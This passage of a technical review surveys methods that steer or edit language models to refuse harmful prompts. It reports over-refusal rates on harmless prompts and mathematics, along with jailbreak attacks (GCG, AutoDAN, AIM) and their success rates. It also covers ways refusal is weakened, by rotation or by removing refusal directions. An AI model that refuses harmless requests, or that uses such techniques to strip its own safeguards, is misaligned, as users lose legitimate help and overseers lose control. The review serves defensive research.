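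In Llama 3.1 8B, a rule based on d alone would push harmless everyday prompts harder than jailbreaks made with GCG. The everyday prompts averaged −51 along d, while successful jailbreaks averaged −26 when made with GCG and −75 when made with AutoDAN, another automated attack. Along e, all seven kinds of jailbreak averaged between −13 and −26, and the three sets of harmless prompts averaged between +6 and +18. When the team dropped the compliance term, the model answered only 74.4 percent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, down from 97.8 percent, and its resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed.

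With both terms, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 55 to 8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 59 to 8 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 70 to 14 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The 55 percent figure for unsteered Llama is calculated from the seven individual results, because the paper's stated average does not match them.

### A probe that predicts an unsafe reply

SafeSwitch uses small trained classifiers as its gate. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, train two of these classifiers, called probes, to read the activations before the model starts its reply. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. Their product is the estimated probability of an unsafe reply:

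p(unsafe) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance).

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply, and does not intervene if the product is below 0.5. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.27, so SafeSwitch leaves the model to refuse in its own way. CAST would steer the model on such a prompt regardless of how likely it was to comply.

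When the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch adds a trained matrix, the refusal head, instead of a vector. It adds this head to the final matrix that turns activations into scores for the next word, not to the residual stream. Han and colleagues trained the head on refusals written by GPT-4 that explain why the request is a problem. They report about 80 percent fewer harmful outputs on the safety benchmarks SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. SafeSwitch needs more preparation than a difference in means because it requires training the probes and a head that amounts to almost 6 percent of the model's parameters.

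### How the gates treat unfamiliar prompts

Kwon and colleagues re-tested all three methods on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of XSTest prompts the model answered, then the percentage of GSM8K problems it solved.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 93.6 / 74.6 | 96.8 / 82.9 |
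| CAST | 87.6 / 0.4 | 93.2 / 1.1 |
| AdaSteer | 94.4 / 71.8 | 90.4 / 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8 / 73.8 | 74.4 / 82.1 |

CAST almost eliminated correct answers to mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues independently measured a score of zero in three models, and both teams conclude that the gate misclassifies mathematics as harmful text. This fits how Lee and colleagues chose the threshold, because their search separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions and did not determine which side mathematics would fall on. AdaSteer has a similar weakness in Qwen2.5, perhaps because its straight lines give unsuitable strengths for activations far from those used to fit them. SafeSwitch left mathematics almost intact but refused many more of the XSTest prompts.

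Both teams were testing methods that competed with their own and had to choose the settings themselves, so the original developers might have got better results. But slightly poor settings probably don't explain a drop from 74.6 to 0.4 percent, especially when two groups report it. Anyone who wants to use a gate should test it on the kinds of harmless prompts their users send.

### AlphaSteer and the null space

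Sheng and colleagues dispense with the threshold. In AlphaSteer, a learned matrix D turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h′ = h + αDh.

Dh should be close to zero when the activation h is harmless, so that the model behaves as before, and close to the refusal vector r when h is malicious.

The null space makes the first condition possible. Suppose all the harmless activations lie on a flat sheet inside a room. The directions at right angles to the sheet form the null space of the harmless activations, and an activation on the sheet has no component along any of them. If D responds only to components in the null space, it gives zero for every harmless activation.

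To find these directions, Sheng and colleagues make the harmless activations the columns of a matrix H. They then compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero, which are the directions in which the harmless activations have no component. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U, the product P = UUᵀ projects any activation onto the null space. They set D = D̃P, so that DH = D̃PH = 0 whatever D̃ is. They can therefore choose D̃ to meet the second condition. They do this with regularised least squares, which has an exact solution, so that D̃P maps the malicious activations as closely as possible to r without using very large numbers.

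As a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmless activations are (2, 1) and (4, 2), a malicious activation is (3, −1), and r = (0, 1).

- Both harmless activations lie on the line through (2, 1). The direction at right angles to it is n = (1, −2), since 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.
- The dot product of n with the malicious activation is 3 + 2 = 5.
- The matrix D = r nᵀ / 5 has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, −0.4).
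- For the harmless activation (2, 1), D gives (0, 0.4 − 0.4) = (0, 0). For (4, 2), it also gives (0, 0).
- For the malicious activation (3, −1), D gives (0, 0.6 + 0.4) = (0, 1), which is r.

A new harmless prompt with the activation (2, 0.9) lies slightly off the line and gets a push of 0.04. A new jailbreak at (4, 1.5) gets a push of 0.2, a fifth of what the known malicious prompt receives. A jailbreak at (6, 3) gets no push, however large α is, because its activation is indistinguishable from that of a harmless prompt. The guarantee for harmless prompts therefore also applies to any attack whose activation is similar enough to theirs.

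When the harmless prompts are varied and outnumber the entries in the stream, HHᵀ usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. A larger percentage gives D more freedom to respond to malicious prompts but also disturbs harmless ones more.

AlphaSteer was tested against seven jailbreak attacks built from 100 harmful questions. The next table compares the results with those for AdaSteer. Each cell gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the seven attacks.

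| Model | Zhao and colleagues: unsteered / CAST / AdaSteer | Sheng and colleagues: unsteered / CAST / AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 / 36.6 / 8.1 | 50.6 / 16.9 / 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 / 58.0 / 8.3 | 79.4 / 32.7 / 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7 / 65.9 / 14.1 | 75.3 / 27.0 / 1.9 |

The results for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer in the two columns can't be compared, because the prompts evidently differed even though six of the seven attacks have the same names in both studies. A role-play attack called AIM succeeded 8 percent of the time against unsteered Qwen2.5 in Zhao and colleagues' test and 75 percent of the time in Sheng and colleagues'. In the latter test, AlphaSteer did far better than CAST and kept the models useful. GSM8K scores rose from 81 to 84 percent for Llama, fell from 96 to 95 for Qwen and stayed at 79 for Gemma, while compliance on XSTest fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points.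 Sheng and colleagues have not established whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models.

All these methods depend on examples of harmful prompts or jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* argues that existing steering defences fail on attacks unlike those in their training data. The new jailbreak at (4, 1.5) in our two-dimensional example is one such attack. The paper proposes simulating the activations of jailbroken models instead of collecting jailbreaks.

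### Rotation in place of addition

Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation. If h = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1), the activation has length 5, and adding 5r gives (3, 9), with length about 9.5. An activation much longer than those that occurred in training can damage the model's general abilities. A rotation instead turns the activation towards r without changing its length. Rotating (3, 4) to (1.4, 4.8), for example, raises the component along r from 4 to 4.8. Rotation can't raise this component above the activation's length of 5, whereas addition can raise it without limit.

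Most earlier rotation methods turn activations within a plane, typically one that contains the refusal direction. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) learn both a higher-dimensional subspace and the rotation within it, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Their main experiments weaken refusal, but they point out that every rotation has an exact reverse, which a defender can apply. The reverse is guaranteed to undo the original rotation, but whether it makes an unattacked model refuse more still has to be tested. A fixed rotation also acts on every prompt, including harmless ones, unless somebody adds a gate.

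### From refusing to offering an alternative

A flat refusal is often a poor reply, even to a harmful request. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to make the model refuse and then suggest something safe, much as safe-completion training does, but without training. They compute a refusal vector from refused and answered harmful prompts. They also compute an alternative vector by asking the model to refuse the same requests in two ways, one with an explanation and a safe suggestion and one with neither, and taking the difference in means. They then remove the alternative vector's component along the refusal vector.

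During the reply, the strength of the two vectors changes with each token. At token i of at most T tokens,

α_refuse = a (1 − √(i/T)) and α_alternative = b (1 + √(i/T)).

For Llama 3.1 8B, a = 1.5, b = 1.0 and T = 512. At the first token, the refusal vector is stronger than the alternative vector. By token 128, the refusal vector's strength has halved to 0.75, while the alternative vector's has risen to 1.5. The model therefore tends to start with a refusal and then move on to a suggestion.

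ALTSTEER's gate averages the cosine between the activation and the refusal vector over all layers, and adds the vector when the average is positive. AdaSteer does nearly the reverse, steering hardest when an activation lies far on the side of compliance. Because ALTSTEER acts when activations already point towards refusal, it improves the form of refusals more than it adds new ones. On four sets of harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell by about one point on three and stayed the same on the fourth. Performance on harmless tasks hardly dropped, with a GSM8K score of 74.3 percent against 74.6 for the unsteered model.

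Llama offered an alternative for 74.6 percent of harmful requests, up from 24.5 percent. But 18.0 percent of those alternatives were unsafe, up from 8.6 percent, so the share of all harmful requests that received an unsafe alternative rose from about 2 to about 13 percent. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this leakage. The method made little difference for Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives most of the time. A developer who mainly wants to block harmful content would do better with one of the other methods.

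### Configurable refusal in vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as well as text. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) reports that steering vectors derived from text do not match those derived from images, and that using the language-model method unchanged does not work. Its defence derives the vector from images instead.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, study refusal based on a question's subject, as in CAST's rules, rather than on harm. An operator might want a model that answers questions on biology, physics and geography and declines all others. Many vision-language models have had little safety training, so telling them to refuse may not produce a refusal from which to extract a vector. With an instruction in the prompt, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused no questions outside biology. The researchers therefore append a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry," to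 each out-of-scope question and compare the activations with and without it. They then train a small network to reproduce this shift in activations while the model runs, with an extra training term that ties the shift to the image.

The network also contains a gate. Removing it left the steered model's refusal rate on out-of-scope questions at 95 percent, but raised the rate on questions it should have answered from 0.5 percent to 97 percent. When biology was the permitted subject, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 95 percent of out-of-scope questions with the full method, compared with 54 percent with a LoRA adapter trained to refuse them.

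### Run-time addition compared with a weight edit

Adding the vector at run time suits an operator who controls the machine the model runs on. Without producing a new model file, the operator can apply the vector conditionally, raise the threshold for applying it after complaints about over-refusal, change its strength from token to token, or switch it off for a trusted customer. Users who have only text access to the model cannot remove the vector.

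Steering usually adds little computation, and the extra software it needs is a greater burden. A constant vector requires one addition for each entry of the stream, and AdaSteer requires two dot products at each layer. AlphaSteer needs more computation because its matrix D has as many rows and columns as the stream has entries. For a stream of 4,096 entries, each steered layer adds about 16.8 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.2 percent of what an 8-billion-parameter model already does.

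Run-time steering does not change a model's weights, so anyone who downloads a published model and runs it with a standard program gets the original behaviour without having to attack the defence. The developer can publish the vectors and the gating code alongside the model, but the recipient has to choose to use them. A weight edit is part of the model file, so it stays in place unless somebody deliberately trains or edits it away. It adds no computation at run time if it only changes existing matrices.

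A weight edit cannot be switched on only for harmful prompts. Its effect can vary with the prompt, as the formula for the sign-reversed projection shows, but only in ways that the fixed matrices allow. The refusal head in SafeSwitch is an addition to the model's output matrix, so a developer could save the sum as an ordinary weight edit and distribute it. Han and colleagues instead use probes to control when the head is active, because leaving it on all the time makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

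## Other low-cost weight edits that strengthen refusal

ROSI computes one vector from activations and writes it into the weights. Other methods that need little compute either calculate the change directly in weight space or leave the weights unchanged and learn one extra input token. Most of them need some training.

### Weight steering

In weight steering, the developer fine-tunes one copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts and another copy to comply with them. The developer then adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

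θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻),

where θ stands for all the original weights, θ⁺ for those of the refusing copy and θ⁻ for those of the complying copy. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, applied the method to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They report that it often generalises further than activation steering.

The subtraction removes whatever both copies learned. For example, if refusal training changes two weights by (0.3, 0.5) and compliance training changes them by (0.3, −0.1), the difference is (0, 0.6). The first weight changed equally in both copies, perhaps because both learned to give short replies, so the edit doesn't change it.

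With LoRA, each copy trains only a small product BA for each matrix, and the edit becomes

W′ = W + α(B⁺A⁺ − B⁻A⁻).

The difference between two rank-32 adapters has rank 64 at most, while ROSI's change has rank one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-32 adapter for all the attention and MLP matrices has about 84 million parameters, and adding the difference between two such adapters changes nearly 7 billion of the model's 8 billion weights.

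*Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, and showed that adding or negating such vectors changes the model's behavior. Two methods applied this idea to safety in 2024. RESTA, by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, takes the difference in weights between an aligned model and a deliberately unaligned one and adds it to a model fine-tuned for a particular task. Safety Arithmetic removes a harmful direction from the weights and also steers the activations.

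Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) object in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* that RESTA requires producing an unaligned model and that its vector depends on which harms the training data cover. Both objections also apply to weight steering, since it trains a second copy of the model to agree to harmful requests.

But leaving out the second copy can produce a model that also refuses many harmless prompts. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned models on about 700 harmful prompts with refusals as the replies, and used the result directly. Across six models and five subjects, these models refused almost every harmful prompt but also between 18.6 and 99.2 percent of harmless ones. The training data had no harmless prompts, which ordinary safety training would include, so nothing in it discouraged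 refusing everything. However, *Safety at One Shot* reports that one-sided training on a single safety example restored a fine-tuned model's safety with no loss of usefulness.

### Restricting the edit to a circuit

Kasliwal and colleagues' own method, C-Δθ, applies the same arithmetic to a small part of the model. They first look for the components that contribute most to refusal, called a circuit, and then train only those.

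The data come from Lee and colleagues, who developed CAST. They include 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts for each of five subjects: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. Each prompt is a variation on a harmless instruction. For instance, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" becomes a request for three words about plotting a heist. The health version asks for three words about feeling unwell, so "harmful" here sometimes means only that a prompt is about a subject the operator wants the model to avoid.

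The search for the circuit uses a technique called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and has four steps.

1. Add a refusal opening, such as "I must politely decline", to a harmful prompt. Run the model and record its activations and its prediction for the next word.
2. Do the same with a compliant opening, such as "Sure! Allow me to".
3. For each output channel of each MLP block, estimate how far the prediction in the refusal run would move if that channel took its value from the compliance run. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
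4. Average the sizes of these estimates over all the prompts, rank the channels of all layers together, and keep the top 15 or 20 percent.

Swapping the channels one at a time would require more than 100,000 runs per prompt in an 8B model. Step 3 therefore uses gradients. In simplified form, the score of a channel is

(b − a) × (average slope of the divergence with respect to the channel),

where a is its value in the refusal run and b its value in the compliance run. The average covers three points on the path between the two runs. A single slope at the refusal run would be useless, because the divergence there is zero, its minimum, and so its slope is zero too. A channel with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and an average slope of −0.5 scores 0.3. A channel that changes a great deal but has no effect on the next word scores about zero.

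The developer then trains one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, as in weight steering, but sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the circuit. The developer multiplies the difference between the copies' weights by α and adds it to the original model's weights, which produces an ordinary model file.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a 20 percent circuit contains 25,395 of 126,976 channels. Kasliwal and colleagues describe the channels as columns of the MLP output matrices, but the count of 4,096 per layer matches the number of rows, one for each entry of the residual stream. Each row has 14,336 weights, so the edit changes about 364 million weights, or 4.5 percent of the model. Weight steering changes a much larger share. Training each copy still updates over four times as many weights as training a rank-32 adapter.

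Most of the chosen channels lie in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, which is odd because Itai and colleagues found that refusal vectors work best in the middle layers, though in a different model. The scoring method may partly explain this. The two runs use the same prompt but different openings, so early channels may score highly because they process different words. Final channels may score highly because different words come next, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers from their search.

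The circuits for two different subjects also share about 73 percent of their channels on average, compared with the 20 percent expected for two random circuits of this size.

### C-Δθ and weight steering at matched refusal

A method can always refuse more harmful prompts by refusing more of everything. To control for this, Kasliwal and colleagues adjusted the strength of weight steering until it refused about as many harmful prompts as C-Δθ, then compared refusals of harmless prompts. They restricted this version of weight steering to the MLP output matrices, the same matrices that C-Δθ edits. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

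| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B, weight steering | Llama 3.1 8B, C-Δθ | Gemma 3 4B, weight steering | Gemma 3 4B, C-Δθ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Hate speech | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Health advice | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Legal opinions | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
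| Sexual content | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

Llama refused 65.0 percent of harmful prompts on average under both methods. It refused 5.6 percent of harmless prompts under C-Δθ and 8.3 percent under weight steering. Nearly all of that difference comes from the crime category, where it refused 77 of the 500 harmless prompts under weight steering and 13 under C-Δθ. On sexual content, it refused almost twice as many harmless prompts under C-Δθ as under weight steering. Gemma refused slightly more harmless prompts on average under C-Δθ (5.6 percent against 5.2 percent), and its refusal rate on harmful prompts was about three percentage points higher.

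Results for the other four models are similarly mixed. C-Δθ led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than weight steering in all six models for crime, but more in four of the six for legal opinions. The two methods' refusal rates on harmful prompts are also not always closely matched. For crime in Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was 87.4 percent with weight steering and only 67.0 percent with C-Δθ, so C-Δθ's lower refusal rate on harmless prompts (10.8 against 18.4 percent) is weak evidence that it is more selective.

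Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gains to the choice of circuit, but the two methods also differed in training. Weight steering used LoRA for 25 passes over about 4,000 examples, while C-Δθ trained the selected weights directly for eight passes. They also chose the strength of C-Δθ under a cap of 10 or 15 percent on refusals of harmless requests, but chose the strength of weight steering to match refusals of harmful requests. This gives C-Δθ an advantage on refusals of harmless requests, the measure that decides the comparison.

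A better test of the circuit keeps the training the same but edits the lowest-ranked channels instead. In Llama, the refusal rate on harmful prompts averaged about 20 points lower with this edit than with the circuit edit. Editing the lowest-ranked channels still raised refusals of crime prompts from 42.2 to 65.0 percent without increasing refusals of harmless prompts, so a stronger edit might have closed some of the gap. In Gemma, the difference averaged under four points. The choice of channels evidently matters, but a developer can train extra refusal into many parts of a network.

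Unrestricted weight steering, with adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, also did better than it appears to in the main comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, Kasliwal and colleagues highlight its results at a strength of 1.5, where the model refused 89.0 percent of health prompts but also 40.2 percent of harmless ones. At a strength of 1.0, it refused 47.2 percent of health prompts and 4.2 percent of harmless ones. For sexual content at 1.0, it refused 83.0 percent of the targeted prompts and 3.6 percent of harmless ones, arguably better than C-Δθ's 74.2 and 3.2 percent. Kasliwal and colleagues argue that refusals of harmless prompts rise too abruptly to tune the method smoothly, but they only tested strengths in steps of 0.5.

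These harmless prompts are all easy, and the unedited models refused at most 1.4 percent of them, so the comparison provides little evidence about requests that only sound dangerous. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judges saw only the first 50 tokens of each reply. C-Δθ trains a model to open with a refusal, so the judges could have counted a reply as a success even if it refused at first and then answered.

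C-Δθ generalised beyond its training prompts. The crime edit raised Llama's refusal rate on WildJailbreak from 32.0 to 83.8 percent, and on a set of 20 legal and tax questions from 65 to 100 percent. The second increase is a drawback for an operator who wants to block only crime, but it is unsurprising given the heavy overlap between circuits.

Kasliwal and colleagues merge separate edits to cover several subjects. Their rule averages the changes where two circuits overlap and halves them elsewhere, which is the same as averaging the two edits. In Gemma, merging the sexual and health edits cut refusals of harmless requests from about 6 to 1.6 percent, but it also lowered refusals from 88.2 to 82.2 percent for sexual content and from 53.0 to 39.6 percent for health. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence that merging makes the edits more selective, but halving the strength of each edit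 would probably have much the same effect.

### Sparse weight editing across languages

A model that reliably refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Bengali. Liang and colleagues try to close this gap without training, by making harmful prompts in other languages produce the same activations as they do in English.

Their method first looks for "safety neurons", the internal units of the MLP blocks that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. A neuron qualifies if its average difference is either more than two standard deviations above the mean for its layer or larger than the neuron's own standard deviation across prompts. If the differences in a layer followed a bell curve, the first test alone would select about 2 percent of its neurons.

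The edit changes only the weights that feed these neurons. Let W be those weights, and let each row of X be the vector that enters the layer for a harmful prompt in another language. The matrix Y holds the neurons' activations for the English versions. The gap to close is

D = Y − XW.

With S for the corresponding vectors from harmless prompts, the method looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖SΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

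The first term is small when the edit closes the gap, the second when it barely affects harmless prompts, and the third when the edit itself is small. This is a form of ridge regression, so it has an exact solution:

Δ = Q⁻¹XᵀD, where Q = XᵀX + γSᵀS + λI.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. The harmful prompt gives x = (1, 1), the harmless prompt gives s = (1, 0), and the gap is 1.9. With γ = 8 and λ = 1, the solution is Δ = (0.1, 0.9), which raises the neuron's input by 1.0 for the harmful prompt and by 0.1 for the harmless one. Without the harmless term, the increases would be about 1.27 and 0.63, so the term slightly reduces the effect on the harmful prompt and removes most of the effect on the harmless one. AlphaSteer has the same aim but projects onto the null space, whereas this formula only penalises changes on harmless prompts.

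Liang and colleagues also limit the rank of Δ, because the edit could otherwise overfit a small set of prompts. They factor Q as RᵀR, compute RΔ, keep its largest r singular components, and multiply the result by R⁻¹. This gives the best edit of rank r, because R weights each error by how much it would increase the quantity being minimised. In Llama 3.2 1B, safety and usefulness were about the same for every rank from 4 to 512.

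The team tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts in eight languages. The table shows how many prompts got an unsafe reply before and after the edit in four of those languages.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
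| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit reduced unsafe replies in most cases. Bengali had the most unsafe replies, and most of them remained after the edit in all four models. Unsafe replies in Hebrew increased slightly in both Llama models. Adding the edit to a model already trained with MPO, a multilingual preference method, usually worked better than either alone. Qwen2.5 3B gave 112 unsafe replies in Bengali with the edit alone, 67 with MPO alone and 25 with both.

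The edit also reduced unsafe English replies in Qwen2.5 3B from 61 to 14. If it only made other languages behave like English, the English results should not have changed, so part of the effect is probably a general increase in refusal, which could also affect harmless prompts. Liang and colleagues found that mathematics and general knowledge scores mostly changed little, but they did not measure how often the edited models refuse harmless requests.

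### A single learned token

*You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Single Token Alignment (STA), which trains one vector and places it before the prompt as if it were the embedding of an extra word. The model's existing weights stay unchanged. For a model with a residual stream of 4,096 entries, STA trains 4,096 numbers.

The vector acts somewhat like a one-word system prompt, except that it can be trained to any value, not just the embedding of a real word. How strongly later tokens attend to it depends on their own activations, so its influence can differ between harmful and harmless prompts, unlike that of a constant steering vector.

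Yu and colleagues aim mainly to reduce over-refusal while keeping the model safe, so the model has to learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. They filter the data strictly to avoid misleading examples and use focal weighting to give difficult examples more influence. Focal weighting usually multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The factor is 0.01 when p = 0.9 and 0.25 when p = 0.5.

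They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness across nine models and ten datasets, including vision-language and reasoning models. The token needs no special steering code, but the software must insert it before every prompt. A recipient of the model can therefore leave it out, as with run-time steering.

### How the edits compare with ROSI

The number of weights an edit changes is a poor measure of how much work it takes. ROSI needs no training, though it changes about 2.9 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B, or 37 percent of the model. C-Δθ changes far fewer weights but requires two training runs for each subject.

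| Edit | Data needed | Training needed | Parameters changed | Selectivity reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSI | 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts | None | Every matrix that writes to the residual stream, each by a rank-one change | Compliance with everyday instructions fell by up to about 7 points |
| Weight steering on all attention and MLP matrices | Harmful prompts with refusing and compliant openings | Two LoRA adapters | Nearly 7 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B refused 1.0 to 4.2% of harmless prompts at strength 1.0, and 1.4 to 40.2% at 1.5 |
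| C-Δθ | 700 harmful prompts per subject, with refusing and compliant openings | A search for the circuit, then two restricted training runs | Up to about 364 million weights in Llama 3.1 8B | Six models refused 0.6 to 15.8% of harmless prompts |
| Sparse weight editing | Harmful and harmless prompts translated into each language; number not stated | None, apart from solving the equation | Weights feeding the selected MLP neurons; number not stated | No test of harmless refusals |
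| Single learned token | Filtered harmful and harmless prompts | One vector | No existing weights; about 4,096 new numbers | Better balance of safety and helpfulness on ten datasets |

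## Whether refusal is one direction

The statement that refusal runs along one direction combines three claims:

- Adding one direction is enough to induce refusal of a prompt that the model would otherwise answer.
- Removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal of a prompt that the model would otherwise decline.
- No other direction carries refusal.

Strengthening refusal with a vector relies on the claim that adding a particular direction makes a model refuse more. The 2024 experiments on thirteen models supported this claim and the claim that removing the direction makes a model refuse less, but they did not rule out other directions that would also work.

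Adding a vector can strengthen refusal even if refusal has several directions. Suppose a model's residual stream has three entries. The first rises for harmful requests, the second rises for questions the model cannot answer, and the model refuses when either exceeds 6. Adding a vector that raises only the first entry can then make the model refuse.

- Adding 7 along (1, 0, 0) changes the harmless prompt (1, 2, 3) to (8, 2, 3), so the model refuses it.
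- Removing (1, 0, 0) from the unanswerable question (1, 8, 3) leaves (0, 8, 3), which the model still refuses.

Here one direction is enough to induce refusal but not to suppress all of it. The direction (0, 1, 0) would induce refusal just as well.

A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. Suppose instead that the model refuses when the sum of the first two entries exceeds 6. It refuses the harmful prompt (4, 4, 1), but setting either of those entries to zero leaves a sum of 4, so it answers. Adding 5 to either entry of the harmless prompt (1, 1, 3) raises the sum to 7, so it refuses. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, yet each can both induce and suppress refusal. They work because both overlap with (1, 1, 0), the single direction that determines whether this model refuses. Finding several directions that work therefore doesn't prove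 that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

### Concept cones and steering dimensionality

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for several directions. It reports multiple independent directions associated with refusal, as well as concept cones with more than one dimension. A cone contains every combination av₁ + bv₂ + … with no negative coefficients and at least one positive one. If v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0), the vector (3, 1, 0) lies in the cone but (3, −1, 0) does not. The definition excludes negative coefficients because they would push the model towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues describe the difference in means as the axis of this cone, which would explain why it works well even if other directions in the cone also work.

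In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions a developer needs in practice to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control over it improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions.

For safety refusals, they took 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, subtracted the activations within each pair, and summarised the differences in three ways. K-means groups the differences into clusters and averages each cluster, so with one cluster it gives the ordinary difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference, so it shows how the differences vary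 rather than what they have in common.

They then added the directions on 50 harmless prompts, and removed them on 50 prompts in each of four conditions, with and without an instruction to refuse. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent. Adding one direction induced refusal almost as well as adding several, and removing one was enough to suppress refusal of harmful prompts. Directions from all three methods worked in Qwen, and those from k-means and SVD worked in Llama. For safety refusals, the results from these two models therefore support the claims about adding and removing a direction, but not the claim that only one direction works.

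Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a question about nuclear fusion because the system prompt says to decline every request. They compared refusing and compliant replies to the same harmless questions. In Llama, the effect of adding directions levelled off at about three with k-means, but removing as many as five did not suppress refusal in any of the four conditions. In Qwen, removing directions changed refusal but also made many replies incoherent. The safety directions hardly suppressed these instructed refusals either.

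This is good evidence that safety refusals and instructed refusals differ, but weaker evidence that instructed refusals need more than five dimensions. The safety directions came from the end of the prompt, before the model had replied, while the general ones came from the end of a finished reply. Activations at that point may reflect the text the model has written more than its decision to refuse. Directions from the end of the prompt, with and without the instruction to refuse, might have controlled instructed refusals better.

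### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared such refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched questions. In one of their examples, the questions ask for the phone number of:

- a character in a made-up novel, which the model cannot know
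- a named neighbour, which would invade her privacy
- the Library of Congress, as the answerable match for the novel
- the building's management office, as the harmless match for the neighbour.

The experiment used six models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. It included only question sets on which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the two matching ones. The vector for each kind of refusal was the difference between the mean activations on the refused questions and on their matches.

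The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a separate part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine c, as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2) respectively, so they are not additional evidence that the two directions overlap.

Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. Their safety and missing-knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19, and their direction for ambiguous questions had similarities of 0.16 with missing knowledge and 0.09 with safety. All three values are still well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random vectors with 2,560 entries.

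The matching probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. In the phone-number example, both refused questions are about a named individual and both matches are about an institution, so both directions include the difference between a person and an institution. Son and colleagues showed that the refused questions had less similar activations than their matches, but this doesn't rule out such a shared shift. Itai and colleagues took their two sets from unrelated collections and compared directions from slightly different layers, and both choices would tend to lower the cosine.

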